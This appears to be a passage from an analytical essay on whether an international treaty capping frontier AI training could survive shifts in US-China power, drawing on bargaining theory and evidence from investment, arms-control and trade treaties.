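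Some treaty proposals assume a regulator that China does not have. A Narrow Path, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would give national regulators independence from politicians and the power to shut companies down. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and when the government set up a separate electricity regulator in the early 2000s, it gave the agency little power. Civil nuclear energy is a more useful model. The Chinese authorities in that field are not independent either, but they are technically competent, and the IAEA inspects some of the country's civilian facilities. An AI treaty could require both technical competence and outside inspections. It could also provide training and equipment to local officials, which would give the treaty's staff an inoffensive reason to be in the country.

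The Hugging Face attack showed that the United States has a version of this problem too. The US government could hardly have stopped agents that OpenAI had not yet linked to the attack.

The other parties should respond differently to a government that finds and stops an illegal run than to one that ordered it, or governments will have a reason to hide what they find. Any government that is caught can blame a company, so the other parties should judge it more by how quickly it switches off the chips and lets inspectors see them than by its explanation. A treaty could set a deadline of a few days for this, after which the other parties would treat the run as the government's own.

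### How good verification has to be

Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring never has to be perfect. A state that is better off with an agreement will not risk losing it for a small chance of cheating successfully, so monitors need to catch only enough cheating to make it not worth the risk. The INF negotiators accepted a system with known gaps for this reason. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) adds that intrusive monitoring makes detection faster as well as more likely, and the timing example shows how much speed matters.

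The argument is strongest when a single undetected breach would not matter much. Coe and Vaynman compare a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons, where one hidden bomb hardly changes the balance, with a limit of zero, where it changes the balance completely. A licensing scheme for large models is like the limit of a hundred, since one unlicensed run might give a company a few months' advantage. A halt on superintelligence is like the limit of zero. If one successful run could kill everyone, a 67% chance of stopping it is not good enough, and the threat of punishment does little to deter a government that expects to be beyond punishment once it succeeds.

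Specialists disagree about whether monitoring good enough for a halt is possible, partly because they make different assumptions about what states will allow. Scher and Thiergart think that verifying many AI agreements is likely feasible, even at short notice, but they assume strong political will. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty objections out of their analysis. Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic because they ask whether rival states would grant the necessary access. Inspectors with free access to every known chip could probably enforce a strict limit today, provided that few chips were hidden, but neither the United States nor China has offered such access.

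False alarms are another difficulty. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. In reality, false accusations happen, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq did not have. An unusual electricity bill or a missing shipment of chips will often have an innocent explanation, and checking it takes time. A treaty that requires a response within two months leaves the parties less time to discover that they are wrong. It would be safer to begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as a pause in chip deliveries, and to require stronger proof before taking any that cannot be undone.

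## Testing whether the terms survive a shift in power

A party that dislikes its treaty can cheat, or it can openly ask for better terms and threaten to leave if the others refuse. The others will believe the threat only if leaving would make that party better off. A drafter can therefore test a treaty by comparing each party's share of the benefits with its outside option, which is what it expects to get if there is no agreement or if it leaves. For a cap on training runs, the outside option is what a state expects from an open race, after allowing for the cost of racing and the chance of losing.

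### When a party can demand more

Suppose restraint is worth a combined 100 a year to two states, A and B. Without a treaty, A would get 40 and B 20, so the treaty adds 40. If they split that surplus equally, A gets 60 and B gets 40. The table shows how this split changes when the outside options change.

| A's outside option | B's outside option | Effect on the 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | Both gain 20 by staying |
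| 30 | 30 | Both still gain by staying, so the split holds |
| 30 | 45 | B leaves unless its share rises to between 45 and 70 |
| 60 | 45 | No split satisfies both, and the treaty ends |

When each state would get 30 by leaving, B has reason to complain, because a fresh negotiation would probably give each state 50. But B would give up 40 if it left, and A knows that, so A can refuse if B asks for more.

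When B's option reaches 45, B gains 5 by leaving. A would rather give up part of its share than lose the treaty, as long as it keeps at least 30. Bargaining determines where B's new share falls between 45 and 70. If A can make one final offer, it will offer 45. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyses a similar case where two states bargain over territory and either can go to war. He calls a state dissatisfied if it would do better by fighting than by accepting the present division. The other state then concedes just enough to prevent a war. In the treaty example, leaving takes the place of fighting.

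A shift in power therefore reopens a treaty only if it raises some party's outside option by more than that party's margin, the difference between its share and its outside option. B started with a margin of 20, so a rise of 10 in its outside option did not change the terms, but a rise of 25 reopened them. A fall in a state's outside option gives that state no reason to leave, but makes it willing to concede more to keep the other state in. If A's option had stayed at 40, B could have demanded no more than 60.

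The margins also depend on the first deal. If A had used its early strength to get a 75–25 split, B would have started with a margin of only 5, and the rise from 20 to 30 would have been enough to reopen the treaty. A state that expects its rival to grow therefore has some reason not to take everything it can at signing. Drafters can also widen every margin by making exit more damaging to the state that leaves.

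### Why lasting terms are harder to agree

A treaty that governments expect to last is easier to enforce, because a government that cheats risks losing many years of benefits. Fearon (1998) accepted this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, but pointed out the drawback that governments have reason to hold out for better terms if those terms will last for decades.

His model has two stages. First, two states choose between two possible deals, each preferring a different one, and both suffer the cost of having no agreement until one gives in. Then they carry out the deal, and each can gain for a while by cheating until the other notices and cooperation ends for good. Cheating does not pay as long as

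*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *s*)]

In this formula:

- *r* is the rate at which a state discounts the future, so a low *r* means that it cares a lot about later years.
- Δ is the time the other side needs to detect cheating and respond.
- *a* is what cheating pays per year until then.
- *c* is what having no agreement costs the state per year.
- *s* is the state's share of the benefits, which add up to 1 per year for the two states together.

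Suppose a state gains 10 a year by cheating, loses 1 a year without an agreement, and discounts the future by 10% a year. With an equal share of the agreement's benefits (0.5 a year), it complies if the other side can detect cheating and respond within about 18 months. With a share of 0.2, that limit falls to about 14 months. Both limits double if the discount rate is 5%.

Fearon treats the state that loses less without an agreement as the more powerful one, so the formula can be used to study shifts in power. If the state with the share of 0.2 grows stronger and would lose only 0.2 a year without an agreement, instead of 1, the limit falls from 14 months to about five. Monitoring that was good enough when the parties signed can then become inadequate, even though the inspectors are as fast as before. A rising state with a poor share is more tempted to cheat as well as to leave.

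Patience has the opposite effect at the bargaining stage, where it delays agreement. In Fearon's main numerical example, with a discount rate of 10%, the states reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time. For more patient states, with a rate of 5%, the same formula gives about 39%, and the average delay rises from one year to two. These figures are for the slowest outcome the model allows, and the states settle sooner in others.

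The result also depends on having only two possible deals. If states can divide the benefits however they like, bargaining theory gives no clear answer, because they typically agree at once when they have full information, but a long standoff remains possible when some information is private. Negotiators of an AI treaty could adjust many things, such as the size of a cap, access to chips or the treatment of existing models, which should help them find a compromise.

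World trade talks fit Fearon's argument fairly well. In the Kennedy Round, the concessions that produced a deal came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

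He also warns against concluding from such cases that enforcement is easy. Governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable tend not to negotiate seriously, or they sign something vague, so researchers who study serious negotiations miss those cases. The United States and China announced a dialogue in September 2026 that limits nothing. One would expect such a vague arrangement if neither government believed it could enforce a cap, but also if neither wanted one.

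### Why a declining state may refuse a good deal

Two states can fail to reach an agreement even when they know each other's strength exactly. Suppose again that restraint is worth 100 a year, this time for ten years. A is ahead, and by racing now it could secure 55 a year for all ten years and leave B with 10. If A signs a treaty instead, B will catch up during the first year and could then get 70 a year by leaving.

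B can offer A at most everything in the first year and 30 in each of the next nine, or 370 in total. A gets 550 by racing, so it races. Both would do better with a steady 60–40 split, which would give A 600 and B 400, compared with 550 and 100 from the race. B would promise to accept 40 every year, but from the second year it would do better by leaving, and nobody can hold it to the promise.

This inability to promise restraint is a commitment problem, which Fearon (1995) used in *Rationalist explanations for war* to explain why states start preventive wars. In his account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria could not have enforced that promise later. Fearon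 thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk a world war, though he does not claim that it alone caused the war.

In Powell's general version of the argument, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus, the amount by which agreement beats what the two sides could secure separately. In the ten-year example, B's prospects outside the treaty rise from 100 to 630 after the first year. This shift of 530 exceeds the initial surplus of 350, so bargaining breaks down. If B could secure less than 50 a year outside the treaty after the first year, the deal would hold.

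Slow change is much less dangerous than fast change, because the parties can adjust the terms a little at a time. Powell shows that this holds even when states bargain over a source of power, such as territory, where each concession weakens the state that makes it. A small concession becomes dangerous when it makes the other side much stronger, for example because the territory includes a mountain pass. In AI, the equivalent would be a level of capability beyond which a model greatly speeds up the building of its successor. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists, but a government that expects one will treat even a modest concession near it as dangerous.

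*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 article to this situation and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Powell's mathematics gives some reason for doubt. For states that care enough about the future, a preventive war pays only if

*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*

where *D* is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the disputed benefits that the war would destroy. If a war destroys a fifth of them, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. A full war between the United States and China could easily pass that mark. Sabotage or a strike on one data centre destroys far less, so the danger of those is greater, provided that they don't lead to a larger war.

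A declining state can also act early by peaceful means, such as refusing to sign an agreement, speeding up its own projects or denying its rival supplies. The American controls on chip exports to China fit this description, since they are partly meant to slow a rival's growth while the United States is still ahead.

States can escape a commitment problem by negotiating over the sources of power themselves. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) presents a model in which war never occurs if the rising state can give up part of its future strength in advance. Chadefaux gives demilitarised zones and missile treaties as real examples. In July 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, but this did not prevent the war.

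A limit on training runs or chips is a deal of this kind, which makes an AI treaty more promising than an agreement that only shares out profits. If B cannot catch up during the first year, A has no reason to race. But Chadefaux also identifies what can make such deals too costly:

- **Third parties.** A cap on two states is less attractive if a third one is growing.
- **Domestic politics.** A government may be unable to get the concession accepted at home.
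- **Fungibility.** The same resource can serve several purposes. Chips that add to a state's military strength also run its businesses, so giving them up costs more than giving up a missile.

### The gap between the United States and China

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months.

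Several measurements in the first half of 2026 suggested that China was catching up with the US in AI. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported a finding by the British government's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

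The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), by contrast, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model to date, was about eight months behind and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap.

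The autumn figures are even harder to reconcile. On 9 October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. By late November, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, a shortfall of about 28%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The American lead on this index rose from about 12 points in September to 18, but Artificial Analysis changed its method in the meantime, so part of the increase may not be real.

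A gap in months is easier to interpret than a percentage, because percentages depend heavily on the tests behind them. But the estimated number of months still depends on the method, since companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have exactly the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains that comparing the Chinese model with the nearest American one above or below it will over- or underestimate the gap. The blogger prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' models.

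Most estimates that measure the gap in months put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones during 2026, with no clear trend. Rankings have changed faster. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, after American companies had released newer models. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the newspaper that the gap is "narrow and fragile". A treaty whose terms followed the latest test scores would need rewriting every few months.

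Test scores would also matter less once a cap was in force. Neither side would be training larger models, so each side's outside option would depend on how fast it could resume training, which depends on chips, factories and engineers. If China's chip industry grew during ten years under a cap, China's outside option would improve even though no Chinese model had. Drafters should therefore watch each party's stock of chips at least as closely as its models.

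### What could move the gap quickly

A government can change the supply of chips within months by changing its rules. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting computing power in Asia to Chinese customers. It also reports that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks access to advanced chips. The article suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, though this is only a projection. DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. If Huawei's chips become good enough, the American controls will lose much of their effect.

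Money also affects how many chips a company can buy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that OpenAI's valuation was near $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion.

Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, and Chinese companies have concentrated on efficiency partly for that reason. They can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on it. American companies have since improved their defences, so the pace of Chinese progress will provide some evidence of how much distillation mattered. If it was important, progress should slow.

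AI-assisted research could change the gap most, because it can build on itself. According to The Decoder, OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models already speed up their research. Suppose a leader is seven months ahead, and AI help lets it do 18 months of ordinary research in a year while its rival does 14. By the end of that year, its lead would be 11 months of ordinary research. The gap could instead shrink if the rival quickly copied the leader's results. Both governments have reason to expect large shifts, but neither can be sure who will benefit.

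### Why both sides may expect to gain

When the gap is small and unstable, both governments are more likely to value their outside options highly. Many policymakers in the United States see AI as a winner-take-all race. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that there was almost no support among them for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they thought it imperative to win. Chris McGuire argued after the September summit that China's government is close enough to believe it can catch up. If A values an open race at 60 and B values it at 45, no treaty satisfies both, as in the last row of the first table.

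Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits or restrictions "as being a trap". At talks between the two governments in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to four people who were there. This suspicion is reasonable for a state that is behind but expects to catch up, because a cap on training preserves the leader's advantage, and export controls make it harder to gain ground if the cap ever ends.

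Sullivan's remark is limited evidence, since it is an American official's account of what Chinese officials think. He also offered a different explanation, that China cares less than the United States about reaching human-level AI and more about spreading existing AI through its economy. If that is true, China would lose less from a cap on frontier training than Washington assumes, and a deal should be easier to reach. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts this explanation. He said that China is behind because its companies lack computing power, and that some Chinese developers have said they may never catch up.

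The two governments have agreed where neither had to give up any advantage. In November 2024, they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Both could still develop AI as fast as they liked, so the promise hardly affected either one's outside option.

Under the model, ordinary changes in the gap would not lead the parties to renegotiate a cap on frontier training, as long as both started with comfortable margins. The cap would be in danger if one government became confident that it could win an open race, for example after a breakthrough in chips or automated research. A government that expected its rival to make such a breakthrough might refuse to sign.

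### Objections

**Power is hard to measure.** The estimates above range from a gap that has effectively closed to one of eight months, and none measures an outside option directly. When a state demands new terms, an analyst can always say afterwards that its outside option must have improved, but that doesn't explain the demand. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon's 1995 article, goes further, arguing that the conditions he describes are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a single war is like explaining why a tossed coin landed on heads.

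This objection weakens predictions about any one treaty more than predictions about many. A drafter cannot name the year a treaty will be renegotiated, but can say that a large shift in power makes renegotiation more likely and use statistical tests on existing treaties to show by how much. The drafter should define in advance which changes would count as a shift, such as a doubling of a party's share of the world's chips, so that later events can prove the forecast wrong.

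**Shared fear may outweigh relative gain.** If both governments believe that an open race could end in catastrophe, both outside options fall. In the case where the options were 30 and 45, B could demand more than its original 40. If both states now believe that a race has an even chance of leaving them with nothing, their options fall to 15 and 22.5, and B is content with 40. Strong fear on both sides could therefore keep a treaty stable through large shifts in power.

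Fear on only one side has the opposite effect. If only A believes in the catastrophe, A's option falls to 15 while B's stays at 45, and B can demand up to 85. A government known to be frightened may have to make concessions to win its rival's cooperation. This gives the less worried government a reason to call the danger theoretical, whether or not it believes that, and gives the more worried one a reason to value shared scientific assessments of the risk.

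In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, caused alarm in both capitals and led officials to explore reviving talks. The September dialogue followed, but it produced no limits. The fear was apparently enough to bring the two governments together, but not to make either give up the race. A serious accident could change this quickly.

Scholars often say that a state refuses a profitable deal because its partner would gain more and later use that advantage against it. Fearon points out in a 1998 article that this concern about relative gains is a commitment problem, and that there is little evidence for it in trade talks among Western allies, where governments mostly just wanted a larger share. The fear is more plausible between the United States and China because AI has military uses, but some of their disagreements may still be ordinary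 haggling, which better terms can settle.

**States may misjudge their outside options.** Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. Their estimated chances of winning added up to more than 100%, and Russia refused to compromise. Fearon explains in the 1995 article that Japan knew more about its own army than Russia did, but could not prove its strength without revealing its plans.

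The same difficulty arises with AI. DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro as roughly equal to current American models, but CAISI's private tests put it closer to one that was eight months old. American companies also have unreleased models that Chinese officials cannot test. A government that demonstrated its best system to strengthen its negotiating position would help its rival copy or counter that system. Either side may also mislead on purpose. Exaggerating strength makes a threat to leave more believable, but the Los Angeles Times notes that China has sometimes claimed to be behind to win concessions.

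Errors in these estimates can block a treaty or prolong one. If A and B value a race at 60 and 45 when the true figures are 45 and 35, they reject a treaty that would have been worth 20 more a year than the race. If a rising state underestimates itself, it stays in a treaty it could profitably leave, and the terms last longer than the model predicts. The date of a renegotiation depends on when governments notice a shift, which may be long after it happened. A public event such as a surprising AI model release could reopen a treaty even if the balance of power had hardly changed that month.

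Better information usually helps, but it does not guarantee agreement. Powell notes that Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure how much he wanted, and fought once it became confident it could not accept his demands. Two governments could likewise learn from inspections and shared tests that their outside options are together worth more than the treaty.

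## Checking the prediction against data on real treaties

If the bargaining model is right, treaties should change more often after one party's alternatives improve. No AI treaty has yet been through a power shift, so researchers can only test this on treaties in other fields. The largest test uses treaties that protect foreign investors.

### Investment treaties

In a bilateral investment treaty, two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly. Germany and Pakistan signed the first one in 1959, and UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, counts 2,943 of them. Most let a foreign company claim compensation from the host government at an international tribunal. Developing countries signed hoping to attract capital, and they now face most of the claims. Kim and Steinbach report in *Rising Protectionism and Foreign Direct Investment* that governments have renegotiated or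 terminated hundreds of investment agreements since the late 2000s.

Huikuri (2023), in *Constraints and incentives in the investment regime*, asked why some governments act against investment treaties while others put up with them. She expected that claims would give the initially weaker state a reason to want change, and that a stronger economy would give it the means. Her dataset covers 2,623 treaties between 1962 and 2019, with one observation for each year a treaty was in force, for a total of 51,702. Her main models use between about 9,600 and 32,000 of these observations because other data are missing.

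To decide which state was weaker at signing, Huikuri mostly compared how much each invested abroad and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. She then measured the shift in power since signing as

Δ*P* = log(*G*ₛ / *G*_w) today − log(*G*ₛ / *G*_w) at signing

where *G*ₛ is the size of the initially stronger state's economy and *G*_w that of the weaker one, with logarithms to base 10. If the stronger economy was ten times as large at signing and is 7.2 times as large now, Δ*P* is about −0.144. A negative number therefore means that the weaker state has caught up.

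Huikuri's main model compares each treaty with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything constant about a pair of countries, such as a colonial past. The model also accounts for worldwide trends. The outcome is whether the parties renegotiated or ended the treaty in a given year, whichever of them started it. The table gives her estimates of how much one more claim against the weaker state adds to the chance of renegotiation or termination.

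| Stronger economy relative to the weaker, since signing | Example | Added yearly chance per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Up by about 5% | South Korea and Bangladesh, 1986–2019 | 0.04 percentage points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Down by about 28% | Germany and South Africa, 1995–2014 | 0.2 points |
| Down by more than 90% | Austria, Denmark or Norway, each with China | 0.6 points |

These effects are small, but they add up over many claims. If each claim has the same effect, as the model assumes, 20 claims against a state in South Africa's position would add about four points a year. South Africa did end its treaty with Germany in 2014. When Huikuri split the data, she found the pattern where the weaker state had caught up since signing, but not where it had fallen further behind. The pattern also held when she used other statistical methods and when she looked only at treaties between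 rich and developing countries.

A shift in power had little effect by itself. In Huikuri's simplest model, closing the power gap by 28% barely affects the yearly chance of change for a weaker state that has faced two claims, but raises it by about 1.1 percentage points for one that has faced 20. Both results assume that the state grows by 4% a year and scores 4 out of 6 for law and order. This fits the model's idea of a margin, since catching up mattered mainly where the weaker state already had reason to be unhappy with the terms.

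Growth and better courts in the weaker state also made change more likely once the gap had closed. According to Huikuri, this is because a country that investors already trust no longer needs a treaty to attract them. In the bargaining model, this means its outside option has improved.

### Exit is more common than new terms

The results support the model less when renegotiation and termination are counted separately. In Huikuri's data, the combination of claims and catching up predicts that one state will end the treaty on its own, but not that the treaty will be renegotiated. The estimated effect on renegotiation is less than a tenth as large and indistinguishable from zero. Renegotiation was more likely when the initially *stronger* state had faced claims, had grown faster or had a more capable civil service.

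In the simplest version of the bargaining model, when one party gains power, the other makes a concession to keep it in the treaty. Weaker states that had caught up apparently did not get such concessions often enough for the effect to appear in the data. Huikuri suggests that the stronger partner usually benefits from the old terms and has little reason to reopen them, which leaves the other state with exit as its only realistic choice. The stronger partners may have misjudged how willing the others were to leave, or they may have lost little when the treaty ended. The second explanation seems more likely to me for a rich country with dozens of similar treaties than for a party to an AI cap, which could end up back in a race.

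Some evidence suggests that power also affects the new terms. Later rules left governments more freedom to regulate investors where claims had mounted and the power gap had narrowed. But Huikuri notes that part of this added freedom comes from states that ended a treaty altogether and so were no longer bound by its rules.

The size of an economy is also only a rough measure of a country's outside option. A growing country changes in many ways at once, and a new government may dislike investment treaties for ideological reasons. Huikuri controlled for changes of leader and, in one model, for left-wing governments, but she could not control for everything. Some terminations had a purely legal cause. Most terminations by mutual consent followed a European court ruling that the arbitration clauses in treaties between EU members were incompatible with EU law.

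### Learning from being sued

Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?*, emphasize learning. Many governments signed these treaties without a clear idea of what they might cost. They find out when they face a claim for compensation, and then look for better terms. On this account, a state may try to renegotiate a treaty even if neither side has gained power.

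Learning alone does not easily explain Argentina's behavior. After it devalued its currency during the financial crisis of the early 2000s, foreign investors who lost money filed many claims against it. By Huikuri's count, it had faced 62 claims, more than any other state. Its government almost certainly noticed the cost, yet it had terminated none of its investment treaties and renegotiated only one.

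But Argentina had not become stronger. The American economy was roughly 30 times the size of Argentina's when the two countries signed their treaty in 1991, and nearly 50 times in 2019. Ecuador acted similarly towards its most important partner. It denounced many investment treaties between 2008 and 2010 but kept the one with the United States at the time, although investors had brought many claims under it.

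The two explanations are compatible, since one is about why a government wants new terms and the other is about whether it can get them. In Huikuri's data, claims against the stronger state predict renegotiation, but claims against the weaker one do not. So learning seems to lead to new terms mainly for states that could already insist on them. Parties to an AI treaty would have plenty to learn, because nobody knows in advance how burdensome a cap on training will be. If the United States and China both found the cap more burdensome than they had expected, either could demand a revision even if their relative strength had not changed.

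### Institutions that have rivals

Lipscy (2017), in *Renegotiating the World Order*, argues that a state's alternatives depend on the field in which an institution works as well as on the state's own strength. Many organisations and governments can provide development aid, so a country that dislikes one of them can take its money elsewhere. An institution in such a field has to adjust to its members or lose them. Where rival institutions are hard to create, members lack alternatives, and the institution can keep unpopular rules for decades.

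He mainly compares the World Bank, which lends for development, with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crises. In Stanford News Service's *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, he explains why the IMF is hard to copy. A rival would need enough money to handle a global crisis, access to sensitive information, and a broad membership that gives political cover for unpopular loan conditions.

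Comparing the IMF and the World Bank is useful because they are otherwise so similar. Governments founded both at the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, both have their headquarters in Washington, their memberships are nearly identical, and both give larger economies more votes. In 1980 Japan had the world's second-largest economy but only the fifth-largest vote in the IMF. Its government began demanding more influence in both institutions and threatened to withhold contributions. Lipscy reports that Japan gained the second-largest vote in the World Bank in 1984, but the IMF's members agreed only in 1990 to give it second place, shared with Germany.

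That is a difference of about six years for one country under nearly the same rules, which is good evidence that the field matters. It isn't conclusive, because IMF votes may be worth more. If those votes determine who gets rescued in a crisis, the countries that hold them have more reason to keep them, whether or not the IMF has rivals.

The UN Security Council is a more extreme example of an institution without rivals. Its five permanent members have held their seats since 1945. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20% of the UN's regular budget, while China paid 3.2% and Russia paid 1.6%. Japan and Germany stayed in the UN even though neither had a permanent seat.

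Threats to leave can fail even when they are credible. In 1984 the United States threatened to leave UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, unless the main contributors got more say. The agency refused and the United States left. Lipscy dates the first serious reform to 1999, and the United States stayed away for nearly twenty years. This fits his theory that such an institution either adjusts or loses members, but the theory doesn't predict which of the two will happen, and that is the more important question for someone drafting a treaty.

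The theory suggests that an AI treaty could be rigid for some members and fragile for others. If a coalition included every major supplier of advanced chips, a country such as the United Arab Emirates would have nowhere else to buy them and would have to accept the coalition's terms. China and the United States could always go back to developing AI on their own, without a rival institution, so the treaty would have to keep both of them content.

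### Arms agreements in Europe

Investment and lending are very different from weapons. For his doctoral thesis, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) collected 29 agreements between European rivals from 1919 to 2015 that limited non-nuclear forces or kept them out of certain areas. He asked when the militarily stronger side accepted a smaller lead. He and Jordan Becker published a revised version of this part of the thesis as an article in the same year.

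In 22 of the 29 agreements, the military balance stayed as it was. In the other seven, the stronger side gave up some of its lead, and in three of those it accepted equality. No agreement made the stronger side the weaker one. This supports the first half of the argument about power shifts, that a treaty usually reflects the relative strength of its parties when they sign.

Lippert tested three conditions: whether the stronger side thought the wider political order was stable, whether it saw the military balance as dangerously unstable, and whether it lacked the resources to keep its lead. Four agreements met all three conditions, and each reduced the stronger side's lead. They were the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the INF Treaty on missiles, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the 1998 Belfast Agreement on Northern Ireland.

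His full model gets 23 of the 29 cases right. That sounds impressive until one notices that someone who always guessed "no change" would get 22 right. The shortage of resources is much more informative on its own:

| Was the stronger side short of resources? | Agreements | Lead reduced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| No | 20 | 2 | 10% |

If resources made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 60 tries. But the evidence is weaker than those odds imply, because Lippert judged from historical records whether each government felt short of money, and he already knew how each negotiation had ended. In the first of the two exceptions, in 1935, Britain let Germany expand its navy from 14% to 35% of British tonnage, partly because it hoped for better relations. In the second, in 2008, Russia agreed to pull its troops back in Georgia although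 little stood between them and the capital.

For AI, this suggests that a leading state will be most willing to accept equal limits when it can no longer afford to keep its lead. A government whose companies can raise almost any sum has less reason to accept them. But the study measures the balance of power only at signing, so it cannot show whether a later shift led states to renegotiate or how long the agreements lasted. In another part of the thesis, Lippert argues that the failure of arms control was one cause of Russia's war against Ukraine, because Russia would have had less motive to invade if it had been more satisfied with the military balance with NATO. But this is a single case, and the war had many other causes.

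### Treaties that nobody defends

Nzelibe (2018) argues in *The Breakdown of International Treaties* that treaties adopted without much domestic conflict are the fragile ones, an explanation that does not depend on power between states. A group that fought hard for a treaty has something to lose and will fight again to keep it. A treaty that passed with general approval may have no such group behind it, so a later government can abandon it with little political backlash.

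This may explain part of what happened to investment treaties. Many governments signed them as routine diplomacy, so few people at home had a stake in them when investors' claims arrived. The INF Treaty also fits Nzelibe's theory. The US Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and the American withdrawal in 2019 met little organised resistance at home. But Russia had broken the treaty and China had never been a party to it, and these facts can explain the withdrawal just as well as the theory does.

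Events since 2018 only partly support Nzelibe's view of the world trade system as an example of resilience. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on steel, aluminium and many Chinese goods. It had also been blocking new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear new cases after December 2019. A government that loses a dispute can now usually avoid a binding ruling by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on imports from almost every country.

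Yet no member had left the WTO by the end of 2025. Its director-general estimated that year that 72% of world trade in goods still followed the organisation's basic terms, down from about 80%. Membership and everyday practice have therefore weakened less than enforcement. A dataset that counts treaty failures by formal withdrawals would record none for the WTO in these years.

The trade dispute also fits the bargaining model poorly. The United States demanded new terms, whereas one would expect the rising state to do so. It was still the strongest member, though its lead over China had shrunk. It may have acted because many American politicians had concluded that the rules now benefited China more than the United States. A state's margin can shrink because it gets less out of a treaty, even if its prospects outside have not improved. The commitment problem also applies here, because the United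 States feared what a stronger China would do later.

The North American Free Trade Agreement suggests that domestic supporters can help an agreement survive. The House of Representatives passed it in 1993 by only 234 votes to 200. When President Trump threatened to leave in 2017, farmers and manufacturers who depended on trade with Canada and Mexico lobbied hard against withdrawal. The three countries negotiated a replacement that kept most of the old terms. A cap on AI training might have fewer such supporters. The burden would fall on a handful of rich companies, which would have strong reason to organise against the cap, while its main benefit, a lower risk of disaster, would be spread over everyone. Companies that make monitoring equipment or hold the few available licences might defend the cap once such companies exist.

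### How far these findings apply to AI

Data are most plentiful for treaties with low stakes. There are thousands of investment treaties, enough for fairly precise estimates, but a government that leaves one risks losing some foreign investment and starting a diplomatic quarrel. A government that left an AI cap might start a race for military advantage. That danger should make exit rarer, but a state could also gain more by leaving first. The investment data don't show which effect would be larger.

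Arms agreements have stakes closer to those of an AI treaty, but Lippert's dataset includes only 29 of them, ranging from the demilitarisation of a few islands to limits on entire armies. There are only seven changes to explain, so a pattern that fits all of them could still fail to predict the next one.

The shifts in Huikuri's data were also mostly slow. For example, Germany's economy shrank relative to South Africa's by about 28% over 19 years, or less than 2% a year. If one party to an AI treaty doubled its stock of chips while the other's stayed the same, the second party's stock would fall by half relative to the first's, and this could happen within a year or two. According to the bargaining model, fast changes are harder to accommodate than slow ones, so estimates based on slow changes may well understate the danger.

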